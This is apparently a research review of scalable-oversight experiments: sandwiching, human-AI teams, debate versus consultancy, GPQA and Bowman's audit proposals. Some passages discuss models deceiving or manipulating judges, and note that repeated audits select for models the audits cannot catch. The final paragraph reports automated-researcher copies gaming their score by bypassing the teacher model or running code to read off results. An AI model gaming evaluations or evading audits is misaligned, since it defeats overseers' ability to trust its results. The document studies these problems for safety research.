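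- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the real task.
- This link still holds when the model moves from training to deployment.
- The performance itself also survives the move.

Bowkis and colleagues wrote these conditions for training tasks, but similar ones apply to tasks that test an oversight method. Success on exam questions would have to indicate success on questions nobody can answer, for later models as well as current ones. The method would also have to keep working as the models change. With an answer key, researchers can check whether the method still works on exam questions with a new model, but not whether that success carries over to questions nobody can answer, because they would need to know how well the method performs on those.

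Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to address the problem with training proxies. One is to develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what will transfer, and the other is to get better at evaluating the real task, perhaps through scalable oversight. The second is circular when the method being tested is itself an oversight method.

They nevertheless recommend experiments on tasks that an expert can easily supervise and a non-expert cannot, which is sandwiching, though they don't call it that. Such tests are worth running even if success proves little, because failure can rule a method out. If a method fails when people know the answers, they have little reason to trust it when they don't.

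### The vanishing upper layer

Models have overtaken experts on GPQA as well as MMLU. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when GPQA came out in late 2023, specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised themselves, and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the expert range within about a year. Two years after the test's release, OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2, compared with an expert baseline it puts at 70%.

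Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a 198-question subset of GPQA, had a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The answer key can still be used to grade answers, but a model with that score gets only about nine questions wrong, and those are the only questions on which an oversight method could do better than accepting its answers unchecked.

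Harder tests leave less room for improvement than their scores suggest. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3%. After Ansari and colleagues had experts repair or remove faulty questions and supply their own reference answers, the model scored 87.5% on the remaining 54 problems. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but much of the apparent gap between the model and physicists came from flaws in the test and its grading.

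Some researchers still use such tests but select the questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes questions from GPQA and two other expert-level sets, keeping only those on which two strong models disagree. If the answer key is right, at least one of the models must be wrong on each question. This selection also discards every question on which both models make the same mistake, and those mistakes may be the hardest for a supervisor to notice.

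Experts remain ahead in some narrower fields. The best of 44 models scored 82.7% in June 2026 on *Pre-Flight* (2026), a 300-question test of aviation operations, against an informal expert reference of about 95%. Such gaps may not last. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that where models overtake experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or beating it in one to two years. A research programme that repeats its experiments with successive models would therefore have to keep finding new tasks.

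The gap is wider in open-ended work. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on 413 complex questions about executive decisions in Europe. Human experts solved more than 90% of them and the best models about half, even by a generous standard. Human evaluators had to judge the answers because neither comparison with a reference answer nor an AI judge reproduced their assessments. The project took more than 4,000 hours of expert time. A sandwiching experiment on tasks like these would need the live experts whom Bowman and colleagues left out to save effort.

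Bowkis and colleagues suggest another source of known answers, research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. These problems do not require an expert who can outperform the model, because later research provides the answers. The supply is limited, so they suggest using older, weaker models to enlarge it. That would make the experiments easier to run but leave the strongest models untested.

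## Later experiments and later judgements

Recchia and colleagues found the link between long conversations and wrong answers on MMLU when they re-analysed the 2022 data, which they had obtained from Bowman.

### Knowing when to ask

On MMLU, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was also lower when participants had reset the conversation at least once, although the instructions recommended resetting. The difference in message counts was larger in a replication dataset from the same team, with an average of 3.6 messages before a correct answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. On QuALITY, the average was 4.5 for both correct and wrong answers.

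Recchia and colleagues suggest that the MMLU result may have arisen because participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A team could then outscore both the participant and the model working alone, even if the participant never caught the model in a mistake.

The correlation alone can't establish this, because people ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. Cross-examination may still have helped on the hard questions.

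But the teams could have reached their MMLU score by choosing well between the participant's answer and the model's, without any skilled questioning. Participants and the model had each scored 57.2% alone. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.428 × 0.428 ≈ 18% of questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would score about 82%. The teams scored 75.4%, which is below that.

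Choosing perfectly is a lot to ask, but a cruder strategy gets almost as far. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options, and always defer to the model when they would have to guess:

- Share of questions they know: (0.572 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 43%
- Team's score: 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

This is surprisingly close to the observed score, given how rough the assumptions are. People and models probably find some of the same questions hard, which would lower the figure, and real knowledge comes in degrees. Still, the calculation shows that sensible deference is enough to explain the MMLU result. It also shows why the advantage would shrink as models improve. Under these assumptions, the team's lead over the model equals the share of questions people know multiplied by the model's error rate. The lead is 18 points for the 2022 assistant, based on its accuracy when simply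 asked the questions, but only about four for a model that is right 90% of the time.

The explanation does not carry over to QuALITY, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. The crude strategy would score 72% there, but participants scored 76.8%. Sampling error could account for the difference, but even perfect selection would reach only 79%, so participants would have had to choose between the two answers almost perfectly. They more likely used the assistant to find the right paragraph and then read it themselves.

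### Two attempts to repeat the gain

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge could help them little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and their instructions included the tactics that had seemed useful in 2022. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

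Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. The model got one of each person's questions wrong, 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. But their overall score implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model had got right.

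The tactics sometimes worked. In 40 of the 72 successful conversations, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

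Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, they were clearly more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. The probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

The experiment also tested whether a model could learn to question itself as people had questioned it, which was a hope from 2022. Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 one participant's transcript at a time and told it to imitate the strategy on new questions. The best transcript raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, the closest any came to their target of a ten-point gain. That participant's conversations were unusually long, which may have helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider.

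Participants in this experiment may have spent too little time on each question, a median of seven minutes, and they had nothing to check the model's claims against. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its argument for that answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

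The list did not help, as people who had it scored 73% and people without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people may have gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A separate group of ten people who used web search without seeing GPT-4's answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 of the others.

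These experiments tested two simple forms of help on two-option questions. Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions likely to be useful, so better guidance might have done more. In the first wave, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it, but that difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer. The group of ten was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

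### How common such gains are

Research on human-AI teams outside oversight suggests that the 2022 gains were unusual. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Recchia and colleagues note that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

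When people did better alone than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better alone, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. In one study they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%, a pattern very close to that in Recchia's first experiment. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%.

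This is bad news for scalable oversight, which is about cases where the AI is better than people, but the average may not apply to every method. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The 2022 participants could also ask follow-up questions and, on QuALITY, search the text. The teams on QuALITY gained even though the model was better than people alone.

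They also saw the correct answer after every question. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the review and found that only ten included such feedback. When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback it tended to do better, by 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain these results.

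If feedback does matter, that is a problem for anyone applying the 2022 result, because people supervising a model on questions nobody can answer will get no feedback. The 2022 data only weakly support this worry, since participants' accuracy hardly rose during the experiment.

### Experts who argue for wrong answers

Bowman's research moved towards debate, one of the methods that the 2022 paper had listed. In a set of slides titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called debate between AI systems with a human moderator his primary agenda for scalable oversight. In a forum comment, he reported that an earlier attempt, which added counterarguments to a time-limited reading task, had produced negative results, but he remained broadly optimistic about debate under less restrictive conditions.

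The next study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), relaxed those conditions. It came from New York University, with Bowman as last author, and used QuALITY again, but this time the judge could not read the story. Two people who had read it argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations, which the judge saw marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Most of the 19 participants belonged to the university's debate team.

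"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. Unlike the assistant in the 2022 experiment, experts assigned the wrong answer had an incentive to mislead the judge.

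Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled expert would obscure it better. Debate should therefore improve as experts become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, however, there was no difference between the methods. The researchers thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough, or that they might not have found the right prompt.

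They expected debate to work better than the open-ended dialogue of 2022, but they did not compare the two. In consultancy, the expert lies half the time, which makes it a much worse source than an assistant that usually tries to help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this makes consultancy a weak baseline, since hearing both sides is bound to beat hearing only the wrong side half the time. A more demanding baseline lets the model argue for whichever answer it chooses. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a modern frontier model.

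Debate also helped judges who lacked expertise rather than access to a text. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's beliefs beforehand. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished almost nine points higher.

Such gains may shrink as models grow stronger. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games in 2025 and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. Every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

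### Questions that a search engine cannot answer

The unassisted participants in 2022 could not use the web, so their low MMLU scores did not show that people with a search engine would also do badly. David Rein, one of the debate study's three main authors, led the design of GPQA, which addressed this problem directly. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions, which skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer. With unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question, they were right only 34% of the time.

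Ren and colleagues quote the designers' hope that this difficulty would make realistic oversight experiments possible. The harder Diamond subset keeps only the questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong, so its questions were selected for the gap between the two groups. A new group of people would probably show a smaller gap, because some of the original answers must have been lucky or unlucky. GPQA gave researchers a clearer bottom layer of non-experts and top layer of experts than MMLU had, until models outperformed the experts.

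### Bowman's later priorities

In a 2024 essay known as the "Checklist", Sam Bowman listed what a company such as Anthropic would need to do for the development of superhuman AI to go well. He called scalable oversight the "central pillar" of training the first systems able to automate much of research. He particularly wanted ways to train trustworthy agents for complex, open-ended tasks, and named limited human attention and reward gaming by models as key difficulties. Both difficulties were much smaller in the 2022 experiment, where participants chose among four answers.

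The essay is also relevant to the measurement problem named in the 2022 paper's title. Bowman thought that safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring, might matter as much in the near term as conventional alignment work, mainly because progress on them looked easier to measure. Researchers can build a deliberately harmful model and test whether the safeguards stop it.

Bowman's 2025 Anthropic essay, *Putting up Bumpers*, proposes relying mainly on audits. Developers would train a model with several methods, including the scalable oversight techniques then available, and then look for signs of misalignment by examining its internal workings and testing its behaviour. If they found any, they would return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Bowman expected this to work for systems at about the level of human experts. He thought the difficulties that motivate scalable oversight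 would start to matter more once systems were substantially better than people at reasoning.

This cycle resembles the outer loop of sandwiching, with audits in place of the experts, and it has the same weakness. Each time developers retrain a model until it passes, they also select slightly for models that the audits cannot catch. Bowman thought that a full set of excellent, varied audits might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three audits, a handful of rounds could be too many.

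As far as is known, Bowman has not directly judged the 2022 experiment. His later emphasis on debate, agents and audits could equally mean that he thought it succeeded as a first step or that it disappointed him.

### Replacing the layers

Other researchers have kept the basic arrangement but filled the roles differently. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used language models in every role. To test their measure of how far a method favours truth over falsehood, they had stronger models with a calculator argue about 100 school mathematics problems before a judge without one. Debate did best. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone or after seeing a single argument with no chance to reply. Conversation seemed to make the judge easier to manipulate. This result is awkward for the 2022 method, but it comes from one small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and people may be harder to manipulate.

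Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to open-ended work. Their non-expert wants a website but cannot write the detailed requirements a professional would. The system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to reply "don't know" or "don't care". It uses each answer to revise the remaining questions, then writes the requirements document. The score is the share of the user's actual requirements that the document meets.

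Compared with ordinary conversation, the method raised this share from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relative gain of 54%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 0.565 to 0.618. In most of the tests, one language model played the user and another graded the results against requirements that a model had compiled from real websites. Zhou and colleagues checked both the simulated user and the model grader against people. The task also differs from answering exam questions, because the user already has the intentions that count as correct and needs help expressing them. It tests whether people can get what they want from a model, but provides little evidence about whether they can tell when the model is wrong about the world.

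*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the loss of the top layer. When a question crosses several specialties, there may be no single expert who knows the answer, but each expert may be able to rule something out. A cardiologist might exclude a heart condition without knowing the right diagnosis. Such judgements are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose there are four options and experts are equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. If the model chooses the excluded option 10% of the time, it is wrong about 30% of the time. The estimate fails if experts mostly exclude the obviously wrong options, because a good model would avoid those anyway.

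Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) replaces people with a weak model that trains a stronger one, much as Bowman had considered doing in 2022. Success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, the weak teacher might score 40%, and the strong model might score 80% when trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 60% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, or 0.5. Two researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

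The copies could submit each idea to a server and receive a score based on known answers. In sandwiching terms, they had unlimited access to the outer loop's feedback, so their methods' results on other tasks are more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding. The second best made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement, though this was a single early trial with a simple way of scoring.

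Some of the copies also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people would need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.
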